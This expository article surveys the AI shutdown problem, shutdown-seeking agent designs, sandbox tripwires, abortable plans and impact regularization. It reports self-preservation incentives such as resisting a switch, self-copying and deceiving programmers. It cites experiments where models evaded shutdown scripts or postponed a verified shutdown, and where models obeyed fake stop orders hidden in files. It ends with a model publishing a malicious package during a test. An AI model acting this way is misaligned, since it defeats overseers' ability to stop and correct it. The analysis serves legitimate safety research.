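# Why an off-switch does not bound an AI agent's side effects: shutdown-seeking agents and impact regularization

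## Background: the broom, the off-switch and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that shuts down when its operators want it to and does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as writing code or moving a crane. Ordinary machines such as lathes do not raise the problem, because they have no model of their own switches and cannot plan around them. An agent that knows about its switch and can interfere with it might do so. Since 2015, computer scientists and philosophers have been working out which goals or preferences would give an agent no reason to interfere.

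*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an "unorthodox proposal" to make an AI system's primary goal its own shutdown, so that it has nothing to gain by resisting. Critics reply that such a shutdown-seeking agent may do a great deal to the world before it stops, and that the programs, machines or other agents it has started may keep running afterward. A story about a broom illustrates both the original problem and this criticism.

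### The broom as a program

In Goethe's ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice alone in his master's house enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The bath fills, but the apprentice has forgotten the word that ends the spell. When he splits the broom with a hatchet, both halves get up and go on carrying water. Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice. Nate Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI, discussed the film's version in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

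In Soares's version of the story, Mickey writes a computer program and the broom runs it. The program uses a utility function, which scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. For each action the broom could take, the program predicts the resulting score. It then searches through the actions and outputs one with a high predicted score. Soares calls this step "sorta-argmax" because a real program can't check every action in the time available, so it outputs the best one it finds. An agent built this way is an expected-utility maximizer. For each action, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then picks the action with the highest total.

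The broom can score at most 1 and gets no points for individual buckets, so its goal looks modest. But the scoring function leaves out almost everything else Mickey cares about. Soares's fuller version of Mickey's own scores includes −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death.

The other problem comes from maximizing an expected score. When the only scores are 1 and 0, an action's expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and no action makes that certain. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the broom puts the probability at 99.9%, has time and buckets to spare, and loses no points for continuing. If another bucket would raise the probability to 99.99%, fetching it would add 0.0009 to the expected score and standing still would add nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket. It would do so even if the bucket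 also raised the chance of a flood by one percentage point, because its program doesn't count floods. That added risk would lower the expected score on Mickey's scale by 0.1, more than a hundred times what the bucket added.

So a goal that looks like a limited task is open-ended. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in a 2016 talk at Stanford, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, from which Soares took the example. Yudkowsky argued that scoring an agent 1 or 0 does not mean it will be satisfied after some finite amount of effort. The broom needs no will of its own to cause the flood. Soares told the magazine Nautilus, in *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), that the broom carries out its task all too well, since flooding the workshop is a good way to be extra confident that the cauldron is full.

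### Why such an agent resists its switch

An off-switch lets Mickey stop the broom, but the same program can favor interfering with him once the switch is in the broom's model of the world. In an invented example, the cauldron ends up full with probability 99.9% if the broom keeps running and 60% if Mickey stops it now, and there is a 1% chance that he will try. Leaving the switch alone then lowers the broom's expected score by 0.01 × 0.399, or about 0.004, which is roughly four times as much as all the remaining buckets could add. A search for high-scoring actions will therefore find ways of keeping Mickey from the switch, if the broom can model him well enough. Soares mentions that a capable system might copy itself to the Internet or trick its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is. He concludes that designers have to do extra work so that the search for ways around the switch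 never starts, and that they should not run code that would resist shutdown even if they are sure the resistance would fail. He does not conclude that a capable system is impossible to shut down.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states that, for almost any utility function, an agent that maximizes it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can reach higher values by continuing to operate. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more exact version, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out step by step. In this version, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone or act to make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it cares only about what follows, not about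 whether it has tampered with the button. Under those assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects afterward. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

Thorstad accepts the theorem's more familiar assumptions for the sake of argument and doubts how much follows from the informal case. Even if staying in operation helps an agent achieve one goal, it may not help with the agent's whole set of goals, which might include respect for human preferences. Concluding that an agent will resist shutdown because self-preservation is useful requires premises about what its goals are and how it weighs them, and those premises are usually missing. This objection seems right, but it does not apply to Mickey's broom, which has exactly one goal. For systems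 with several goals, the strength of the incentive to resist shutdown is an open question that the general argument cannot settle.

### Corrigibility and the five desiderata

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its operators, including shutdown and changes to its goals. They set at least four requirements for such an agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even when it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

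The shutdown problem is a miniature of this. In the paper's model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at writing down their own goals, the function U_N, which may be mistaken. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single utility function that satisfies five desiderata:

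1. When someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to keep anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too. (A subagent is any agent or goal-directed program that the agent creates or starts, including copies and successors of itself.)
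5. In all other respects it pursues the programmers' ordinary goals, U_N.

The second and third items are hard to satisfy together. The agent will try to keep the button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down is too small, and try to get it pressed if the reward is too large. In the second case, an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. Utility indifference, which makes the agent's payoff exactly equal whether or not the button is pressed, removes the simplest forms of both incentives, but none of the functions in the paper meets all five desiderata.

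Later definitions are narrower. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His definition drops the separate requirement about subagents. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Each definition is reasonable for its author's purpose, but a proof or proposal can solve "the shutdown problem" under one of them without addressing everything on the 2015 list.

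The 2015 model assumes that somebody can write down U_S, that is, can specify what shutting down safely consists of. In a footnote, Soares and colleagues call this assumption "unrealistic" and say that defining safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely touched the outside world could save its state to disk and cut the power. Their harder case is an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of the heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives may endanger people nearby, but first taking down everything it has put up would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days after the order to stop. Yudkowsky makes the same admission more bluntly in his talk, saying that nobody has a utility function that means "do nothing".

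### Three questions about an off-switch

"Can we switch it off?" runs together three questions, and a design may do well on one of them and badly on the rest.

The first three desiderata and nearly all the experiments concern whether the agent will let its operators press the switch. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions told them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad attributes the high figures more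 to unclear instructions than to settled resistance.

Newer results mostly fit that reading. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work and gave seven current models a way to verify that each request came from the operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases when repairing real software projects, 3.6% on command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Without a way to verify requests, the rates mostly rose, in one case (Anthropic's Fable 5 on the command-line tasks) from 0% to 23%. However, a model that readily obeys stop requests can also obey fake ones. When the researchers removed verification and hid a fake stop order in a file or query result, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 runs.

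Some of the remaining refusals resemble the broom's behavior. Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it, stating that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". The overall rates are low, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason does not establish a model's underlying motivation. Still, the tests do not support the idea that a verified order is always enough to stop a model.

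Pressing the switch may not stop everything the agent has started. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, a reply that chooses to terminate counts as a stop, and on the two benchmarks the researchers did not execute the models' commands. A perfect score on those benchmarks therefore does not rule out background processes that keep running after the stop. The apprentice's hatchet is an older example of this failure. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the problem in its formal statement of the shutdown problem. Its shutdown variable covers the system "and any subagents", so an agent that has already created subagents nobody can correct may be unable to shut down even if it tries. Of the five desiderata, only the fourth deals with this.

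An agent may have changed a great deal by the time it stops, and the effects may continue afterwards. If Mickey's broom halted at his first word and had animated no other brooms, the workshop would still be under water, and the water would still be running down the stairs. None of the five desiderata clearly rules this out. Under the fifth, the agent pursues U_N fully until somebody presses the button. Any requirement to leave things safe afterwards would have to come from U_S, which nobody can yet write.

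A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require. Impact regularization adds a penalty to an agent's objective that grows with how much the agent changes the world, so that it prefers plans with few side effects. Yudkowsky treated low-impact agents and suspend buttons as separate open problems. In his simplest version of a low-impact agent, the penalty is a measure of the broom's impact, subtracted from its score. It applies from the first bucket, whether or not anyone ever reaches the switch.

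## The case for agents whose goal is to be shut down

Most work on the shutdown problem aims to design an agent that neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. A few researchers have instead questioned whether it is so bad for an agent to cause its own shutdown. If an agent whose goal is to be shut down becomes too capable for its operators to control, it should first use its new abilities to shut itself down.

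### Death in a model of an ideal agent

The idea can be made precise using AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward, trying to collect as much reward as it can over time. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to prove things about very capable agents before anyone knows how to build them.

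The probabilities of an agent's possible next observations should add up to 1. AIXI's can add up to less, because it uses programs to predict observations, and some programs stop producing output. No general method can tell in advance which ones will. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. For example, if the agent's model gives 70% to one observation after a certain action, 20% to another and nothing to the rest, the remaining 10% is the chance that no observation arrives. The agent would then never act again, because it chooses each action in response to its latest observation.

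Martin and colleagues proved that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every later step. Nobody has to program that zero, because the missing 10% adds nothing to the expected reward.

The sign of the rewards therefore determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.4 per step will carry on rather than take an action that would certainly kill it, because death is worth 0. If every reward were lowered by 1, carrying on would be worth −0.6 and the agent would choose death. In standard reinforcement learning, the same change would leave its choices unchanged. The paper proves both cases for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain immediate death as long as some alternative has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it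 takes a certainly fatal action as soon as one is available. Each step it waits brings another negative reward, so it also prefers to stop soon.

Martin and colleagues suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that halts an AI system once it crosses some line. Earlier tripwires needed somebody to specify the line, and a clever enough system might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no specified line, because it destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, instead of making itself more intelligent. They called the suggestion tentative, and warned that an agent seeking its own destruction is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

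But the paper also shows that when AIXI has to learn about its environment, each risky step it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe, because only its own death could prove it wrong. In the limit, it becomes certain that it will survive on its present course, whatever the true risk. It can still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it. A death-seeking AIXI that had survived several attempts would therefore tend to give up on those methods and look for new ones. This is an inference from the theorem, and real agents may not learn this way, but it suggests that it is important for the first method to work.

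### Goldstein and Robinson's design

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Shutdown is easy to describe and achieve, unlike the human goals that most attempts to choose a safe goal for an AI try to match. Shutdown itself is of no use to anyone, so the operators get useful work by putting an obstacle between the agent and shutdown, then removing it once the agent has done the work. Goldstein and Robinson call this strategy "beneficial goal misalignment" and the obstacle an "unfriendly environment".

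The agent should also be able to overcome the obstacle to shutdown if it becomes dangerous. Operators who worry about hacking can lock the shutdown button in a safe that can be opened by cracking its cryptographic codes, and offer the agent access in exchange for completing tasks. The agent then works for access unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts itself down. If operators worry about the agent gaining internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If they worry about a robot escaping from a locked room, they can put a clearly marked shutdown button outside the door. To guard against disobedience, they can give the agent the goal of shutting down but order it not to, so that it can shut down only if it learns to disobey.

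In the 2023 draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Goldstein and Robinson wrote that the agent should be able to shut down if, and only if, it develops a dangerous capability. Taken literally, this rule forbids letting the agent shut down as a reward for finished work, which the same draft proposed. The published version drops the "only if". The agent must still be able to shut down once it becomes dangerous, but the operators may also let it shut down after it has achieved enough of their goals.

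Shutdown seems easier to specify than most goals, which is part of the design's appeal. Designers who reward slightly the wrong thing can get strange results. In one case, they wanted a system to stack Lego blocks and rewarded it according to the height of the bottom of the second block, so it learned to flip the block over. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as bringing the agent's use of computing resources below a threshold, since an agent may need to monitor that use anyway. To train the agent, designers would put it in an environment with a shutdown button and give it a large reward each time it pressed the button. The same goal would serve for any job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips would not help someone who wanted a system to run a business. Goldstein and Robinson also expect training an agent to seek shutdown to be considerably easier than training in the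 exact balance of rewards that utility indifference requires.

The threshold measures only the agent's own activity, not the state of the world when the agent stops. Training could also mistakenly teach the agent to care about pressing the button rather than about stopping, and the agent might then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards, as in the AIXI work, as a possible remedy.

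In a comment under the draft, the writer Gwern raised a more basic doubt, that a general-purpose model trained this way would learn to press the button in the training environment, where pressing it is rewarded, but would have no reason to look for one anywhere else. Goldstein replied that newer agents built around language models are given their goals in English, and that "your goal is to be shut down" is well defined compared with "promote human flourishing". That is true, but it helps only if the model reliably pursues the stated goal. The published paper acknowledges that an agent may learn a different goal from the one its designers intended.

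### Why an agent that is off cannot overshoot

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same dangerous subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown goal avoids one form of this convergence, which they call entrenchment. An entrenching agent keeps trying to make success more certain after it has succeeded, as Mickey's broom does in *Fantasia*.

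An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips would keep making them even after a million if it maximizes expected utility, never assigns zero probability to anything that could happen, and gets utility only from making at least a thousand, with no penalty for making more. It would use up resources until it was competing with humanity for them. A goal of exactly a thousand paperclips would remove the reason to make extra ones, but the published version adds that the agent might count and recount them. A deadline may also help, unless the agent is unsure what time it is.

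Shutdown differs from other goals because an agent that achieves it can no longer act. Entrenchment requires an agent that has reached its goal and can still act to make success more certain. Any entrenchment over a shutdown goal must therefore come before the successful attempt.

Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that might want to disempower humanity before attempting shutdown, in case the attempt fails and people stop it from ever trying again. They answer that trying to disempower humanity could also get the agent blocked, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown is the more reliable plan.

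How good this answer is depends on how reliable the button is and what happens if a press fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets one attempt and the button works 99.9% of the time. Elaborate preparations would raise this to 99.99%, but with a 1% chance that the operators notice and permanently lock the agent away from the button. Preparing first would then succeed with probability 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 99.0%, so the agent presses now. If the button worked only 90% of the time, preparing first would be much better. If a failed press did not reduce the agent's later chances, it could press immediately and prepare only if it was still running.

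The published version adds that people who notice the agent trying to disempower them can let it shut down. But if the agent expects that response, getting caught has no downside for it, and the trade-off that was supposed to deter it disappears.

A paperclip maker can falsely believe that it has finished. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking agent should worry less about this kind of mistake. They borrow Descartes's argument that any thinking thing can be certain that it exists. If shutdown means ceasing to exist, a thinking agent can be certain that it has not shut down. They moved this argument from a footnote in the draft to the main text of the published paper. It removes one reason for endless checking, but the agent still can't use it to determine beforehand whether the button will work.

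The argument works best for agents that want to be shut down permanently. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defenses so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. Training might also produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible, and Goldstein and Robinson think such an agent would be particularly likely to entrench itself.

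### A tripwire that the agent tries to set off

Operators of a released system cannot easily watch for every new ability it might develop. If dangerous abilities also make shutdown possible, a shutdown-seeking agent that gains one will use it to get shut down, and the operators will learn what it could do. Goldstein and Robinson think this is perhaps the design's biggest advantage. Even if a system shuts down at once without doing any work, its designers learn that they have underestimated it.

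The arrangement seems to give the agent a reason to become dangerous. A footnote in the draft suggested avoiding this with a goal of the form "either do not develop the dangerous capability, or shut down", which an agent that stayed harmless would already have achieved. The footnote also described designing a reward with that structure as a challenge, and the published paper omits the footnote. In the published version, Goldstein and Robinson answer that dangerous abilities are useful for most goals, so other agents would want them just as much, and that designers should make the assigned work the easiest route to shutdown. This protects less than the footnote's goal would have, since the agent still gains from learning to hack whenever hacking is quicker than doing the work.

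Proponents of shutdown-seeking agents list some failures that a shutdown goal does not address. A system that has learned some other, dangerous goal may behave well during testing so that its developers release it, and a system might lose its shutdown goal later. A shutdown-seeking agent may also resist attempts to remove that goal, so it is not necessarily corrigible in the wider sense. Their main response to the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off is that designers would have to build better environments.

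The agent may also be less useful than one with an ordinary goal. AI researchers call this kind of loss a safety tax, and Thorstad argues that technical strategies for the shutdown problem, including this one, impose a high safety tax. Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test the development process and then deploying systems with other goals. They concede that the deployed systems would have no tripwire.

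### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer develops the tripwire into a fuller design. Like Goldstein and Robinson, he considers rewarding the agent with shutdown, but he also describes an agent whose primary goal is its own shutdown and whose secondary goal, if it fails at that, is whatever work its operators want. He compares this to a safety valve that opens when pressure gets too high. Ordinary shutdown requires people to recognize that a system is too capable and then give up the benefits of running it, and by the time they act, the system may be able to stop them.

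The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, and communicates with people through a limited channel such as text messages. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, just strong enough that an escape would start to worry the designers. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button is immediately outside it. The designers make the outer sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the world, as hard and slow to escape as they can.

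Designers should make sure that an agent can use any worrying ability to get out of the inner sandbox quickly. For unrestricted web access, they could set up a public page that opens the sandbox, or simply shuts the agent down, after a single visit. For manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would be easier to solve than manipulating someone. Conitzer prefers puzzles that an agent solves right away or never. Otherwise a system might work for years, until people relied heavily on it, and then reach the button.

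The wording of the goal matters too. An agent whose only goal is to press the shutdown button might find a way to press it and keep running. If its only goal is to shut down, it might choose a destructive method, such as blowing up the world, which is Conitzer's example. He suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

### The conditions for a proof

Conitzer also asks what would have to be true for the scheme to work for certain. He describes a system by its capabilities vector, a list of scores for its different abilities. Take any dangerous vector *c*. He assumes that there is another vector *a*, lower than *c* on every score, for which four conditions hold:

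- (a) A system with the scores in *a*, or any higher scores, can break out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) Before building *c*, developers will try out a system *b* that lies between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- (c) System *b* will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger systems.

Therefore, nobody ever creates a system with the scores in *c*. Anyone who did would have tried *b* first, but *b* could and would have broken out, and the developers would have stopped there.

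The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Conitzer offers it to show how much has to go right. Condition (a) requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability. A system that is dangerous because it is an excellent hacker must be able to leave the inner sandbox even if its social skills are poor, so a single exit that requires every skill at once is not enough. Condition (b) fails if capabilities jump past the range where an agent can escape but is not yet dangerous. Condition (d) fails if developers respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

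Condition (c) is about the agent itself. Conitzer imagines a model whose earlier training taught it to complete every objective. If it were told to shut down first and work second, it might put off the shutdown until it had done the work. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 similarly postponed a verified shutdown, although nobody had given it a shutdown goal.

A more modest claim is that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Conitzer thinks even this cannot be proved in general, because an AI that was more powerful than its makers intended might happen to do a great deal of good if it stayed on. The claim also requires assuming that people want any system with worrying capabilities to stop. It can still hold if designers miss one dangerous ability, because another that they did foresee may appear first and trigger the shutdown.

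### Side effects the design should prevent

If all goes as these researchers hope, the agent will not disable its switch, deceive its operators to stay on, or copy itself elsewhere, because it does not value survival. It will use any dangerous new ability on the safe or the inner sandbox and leave the outside world alone. After it stops, it will take no further steps to make sure it succeeded.

Goldstein and Robinson's version should also prevent the extra buckets. Suppose the only goal of Mickey's broom was to stop, and he had promised to say the stopping word once the cauldron was full. When he said it, the broom would have achieved its goal and would fetch no more water. Conitzer's two-goal version does not guarantee this. If the broom had no way to get the stopping word, it would fall back on filling the cauldron, and if that goal scored 1 for full and 0 for empty, it would fetch extra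 buckets again. Conitzer expects designers to make the secondary goal safe by other methods and to add the shutdown goal as a failsafe.

Neither version penalizes the agent for side effects, such as the water that the broom spills along the way. Goldstein and Robinson rely on the agent's lack of dangerous abilities to limit the harm it does while it works. Conitzer wants a powerful agent to shut down "gracefully and quickly", without changing the world much, and admits that this is hard to specify. He thinks research on minimizing an agent's impact complements his design, because with a better definition of low impact, designers could tell the agent to press the button and do nothing else.

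## The objection that stopping an agent does not stop what it has started

Critics of shutdown-seeking agents object that shutdown stops only one machine, when the danger may by then lie in other machines or in changes the agent has already made. They can grant that the agent wants to stop, that the button works, and that the agent stops the instant somebody presses it. An agent that pressed its shutdown button and did nothing else, as Conitzer would like, would still leave behind whatever it had built before it reached the button.

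### The pink car and the abort button

In *Abortable plans*, a one-paragraph wiki entry, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI whose operators tell it to paint a car pink. The AI starts by building nanomachines, microscopic machines that copy themselves and will do the painting. Its designers have given it a shutdown button and a utility function that makes it obey. When they press the button, the AI switches itself off, or saves its state to disk, and takes no further action. But the shutdown might not affect the nanomachines it has already built, which could go on copying themselves.

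In Yudkowsky's example, the nanomachines remain after the AI is shut down, even if it never resists or manipulates its operators. He assumes that the designers have solved the part of the shutdown problem that most researchers work on.

Yudkowsky's remedy is an abort button. The AI builds its nanomachines so that the operators can give an abort instruction at any time. When they do, all the nanomachines, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves, with as little further action by the AI as possible. He calls a plan abortable if the operators can readily switch it to having very low net impact on the world, counting both the part already carried out and the abort itself.

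A shutdown requires only that the agent do nothing further. Abortability requires that whenever an abort begins before the job is finished, the abort and everything the agent did before it together have little impact. A plan is therefore not abortable if there is even one minute when aborting it would make that combined impact large.

An agent can obey a shutdown order without having prepared for it, but whether it can abort depends on what it did earlier. If the nanomachines have no way to destroy themselves, ordering an abort ten minutes later can't give them one. Aborting also usually requires some action, even if only sending a signal, so an agent that stopped all activity when given the order might be unable to carry it out. Conversely, an agent could have an abort button but no off-switch, if it undid its work on request but kept running.

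Soares and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their example of a half-finished building, where dropping the controls at once could endanger people and taking everything down could keep the agent active for days. Yudkowsky's definition addresses part of this by requiring the agent to prepare for a stop in advance. A construction agent with an abortable plan would organize its work so that it could park the cranes safely within, say, a minute of any order to stop. This would probably slow construction. It would also rule out some jobs, such as demolition, because the agent could not restore a half-demolished building. Yudkowsky does not say how to measure impact, which is itself a hard problem, or how to train an AI to plan this way.

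### An off-switch in every design

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in fiction. His forum post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) announced a list of corrigibility principles he was writing for an online novel with a co-author. The principles come from dath ilan, an invented world whose researchers are far ahead of ours in the theory of safe AI. They are meant for a system that carries out a single task, or one class of tasks, without destroying the world. Yudkowsky wrote the list in an afternoon and challenged readers to produce a better one before he published it. He said he had already written up some of the items more seriously elsewhere, and abortable plans seem to be one of them.

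In the story, it is trivial to build a system that accepts its off-switch and doesn't try to get anyone to press it. The dath ilan researchers have moved on to a harder goal: they want every design and strategy the system produces to contain its own off-switch. Operators could then abort them individually or all together, with low impact from that point on.

In Yudkowsky's broom example, a naive off-switch turns off only one broom. Before anyone uses the switch, that broom might animate other brooms that have no off-switches, or build some other automatic process for filling the cauldron.

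This principle is broader than the fourth desideratum of Soares and colleagues, under which an agent should build subagents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands, because it also covers automatic processes. Suppose Mickey's broom runs a hose from the river to the cauldron, starts the water flowing, and then stops when he tells it to. The hose has no goal and can't obey a command, so it is not a subagent, but it will keep filling the cauldron until the workshop floods. Under the 2022 principle, the broom would have had to fit the hose with a tap that Mickey could reach.

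Individual and collective aborts have different uses. If one of twenty brooms is spilling water, Mickey will want to stop only that broom. If the brooms are multiplying, he will need to stop them all at once.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post that he did not know what he would do with a long list of properties such as "shuts down when asked". He was more interested in why a system would have them. But in one of his own examples, he ranked an agent's possible responses to an order to turn off, and leaving other systems running counted against it. The best response was to turn off promptly and clean up by shutting off other systems, and turning off without cleaning up was worse. Worse still was staying on, or deliberately leaving debris, and trying unsuccessfully to keep the person from giving a low reward. An agent that overpowered the person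 would escape the low reward altogether.

Christiano used the example to argue that corrigible and incorrigible behavior are different in kind, because intermediate behaviors get poor ratings. His ranking also suggests training agents to clean up by giving lower ratings to those that leave their other systems running. This works only if people notice those systems. They would probably notice a broom, but they might miss a nanomachine or a program on somebody else's server.

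### Two obstacles for a shutdown-seeking agent

When Goldstein and Robinson posted their draft in 2023, Christopher King replied with a comment quoting Yudkowsky's broom passage. He believed someone had already proposed shutdown-seeking agents, but wasn't sure who was first. He said the main obstacles were that the proposal did not solve impact regularization and did not provide a more general kind of shutdownability than the one the draft described. The comment is two sentences and a quotation, so its force depends on how well the passage fits the proposal.

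The comparison fits closely because, under the computing threshold that Goldstein and Robinson suggest, a broom would achieve its goal by stopping, whatever other brooms were doing. The goal would give it no reason to fit those brooms with switches or to keep the floor dry.

Designers could widen the goal so that the agent wants itself and everything it has started to be off. But this would weaken one of the proposal's main attractions, that an agent which has succeeded is off and can't overshoot. Success would now also depend on machines that may keep running after the agent stops, so the agent would have a reason to check them before shutting itself down. It could never be completely sure that it had found them all, so it might overshoot by searching again and again. Designers would need some way to make it settle for a reasonable search.

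King's two obstacles correspond to separate items on Yudkowsky's list. The first item, low impact, means that the system should look for solutions with few effects beyond those of almost any ordinary way of doing the task. Yudkowsky suggests that this might keep a broom from flooding a workshop, since filling a cauldron doesn't normally require a flood. He deals with the extra brooms under shutdownability.

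This division may explain why his two accounts of aborting differ. The 2016 definition counts the impact of everything the agent did before the abort, while the 2022 principle requires only low impact afterwards. A broom that flooded a room and then stopped would fail the 2016 test, but it could pass the 2022 one if the water did little further damage. The 2022 wording can be narrower because a separate principle on the list covers the flood. A shutdown-seeking agent has no such principle unless its designers add one.

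People who study the agent's preferences know that a shutdown should stop more than the agent itself. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the problem as building an AI that follows one goal until somebody presses its button and another goal afterwards. The second goal presumably has the AI shut down itself and all its associated tools and "children", but the post sets that part aside as "flavor text". This is reasonable when the question is how to get an agent to change goals, but the nanomachines, the hose and the extra brooms all belong to the part that the post sets aside.

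### Thirty-two brooms

Switching off one agent can achieve little if it has already started others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mickey starts with one broom and every broom animates another each minute. After five minutes there are 32 brooms. If Mickey then stops only the first, 31 remain, and a minute later there are 62 instead of 64.

The total stays about 3% lower than it would have been for as long as the doubling continues. The remaining brooms are log₂(32/31) minutes, or less than three seconds, behind where they would have been. If Mickey had said the word at the start, he would have stopped everything. Saying it after one minute would have cut the number of brooms from two to one and set them back by a minute.

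He could also stop the brooms individually. If he stopped 16 of the 32 straight away and another 16 at the end of every minute, the number would keep returning to 32. If he stopped only 15 each time, there would be 34 brooms after six minutes, 38 after seven, 46 after eight and 62 after nine.

A collective abort would stop all 32 brooms only if it reached every one. If it missed one, there would be 32 again five minutes later. Even if each broom had only an independent 1% chance of ignoring the command, the chance that at least one of the 32 kept going would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%. After ten minutes there would be 1,024 brooms. If Mickey aborted then, he should expect about ten to keep going, and there would be 1,024 again in under seven minutes. This is why it matters that Yudkowsky's abort instruction also reaches the copies.

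The objection doesn't depend on rapid growth. Doubling every minute is an extreme assumption, and a shortage of wood would slow the brooms down, but even if they had stopped multiplying at 32, switching off the first would still leave 31 carrying water.

### One broom in a flooded room

Impact is a separate obstacle because it remains even without copies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single broom brings 10 liters of water every 30 seconds and the cauldron holds 200 liters. The cauldron is full after ten minutes, but Mickey has fallen asleep and doesn't stop the broom until an hour after it started. By then it has brought 1,200 liters, and 1,000 of them are on the floor. In a 4-by-5-meter workshop, that water is 5 centimeters deep.

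The broom stops at once, but the water is still 5 centimeters deep. The broom didn't resist or trick Mickey into stopping it. It has left no other broom or hose running, so even a shutdown that reached everything it had ever started would have nothing more to switch off.

If Mickey had woken after eleven minutes, he would have found only 20 liters on the floor. So an off-switch can limit damage, but how much depends on how soon somebody uses it. An agent that works much faster than its operators can follow may do most of its damage before they see a reason to stop it.

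An abortable plan would do better. The broom might install a drain before fetching any water, so that the abort could empty the room. But draining the room would not restore a spell book that the water had ruined. The broom has to avoid causing damage that nobody can undo, so its objective must count side effects while it is still working. Impact regularization is an attempt to do this.

### Effects that remained after real tests

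The pink car and the brooms are thought experiments, so they establish that an agent can stop and leave something harmful behind, but not how often real systems will. Two incidents from 2026 show that it can already happen on a small scale.

On 30 July, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package on a public registry during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems outside the test. The registry's security systems then removed it.

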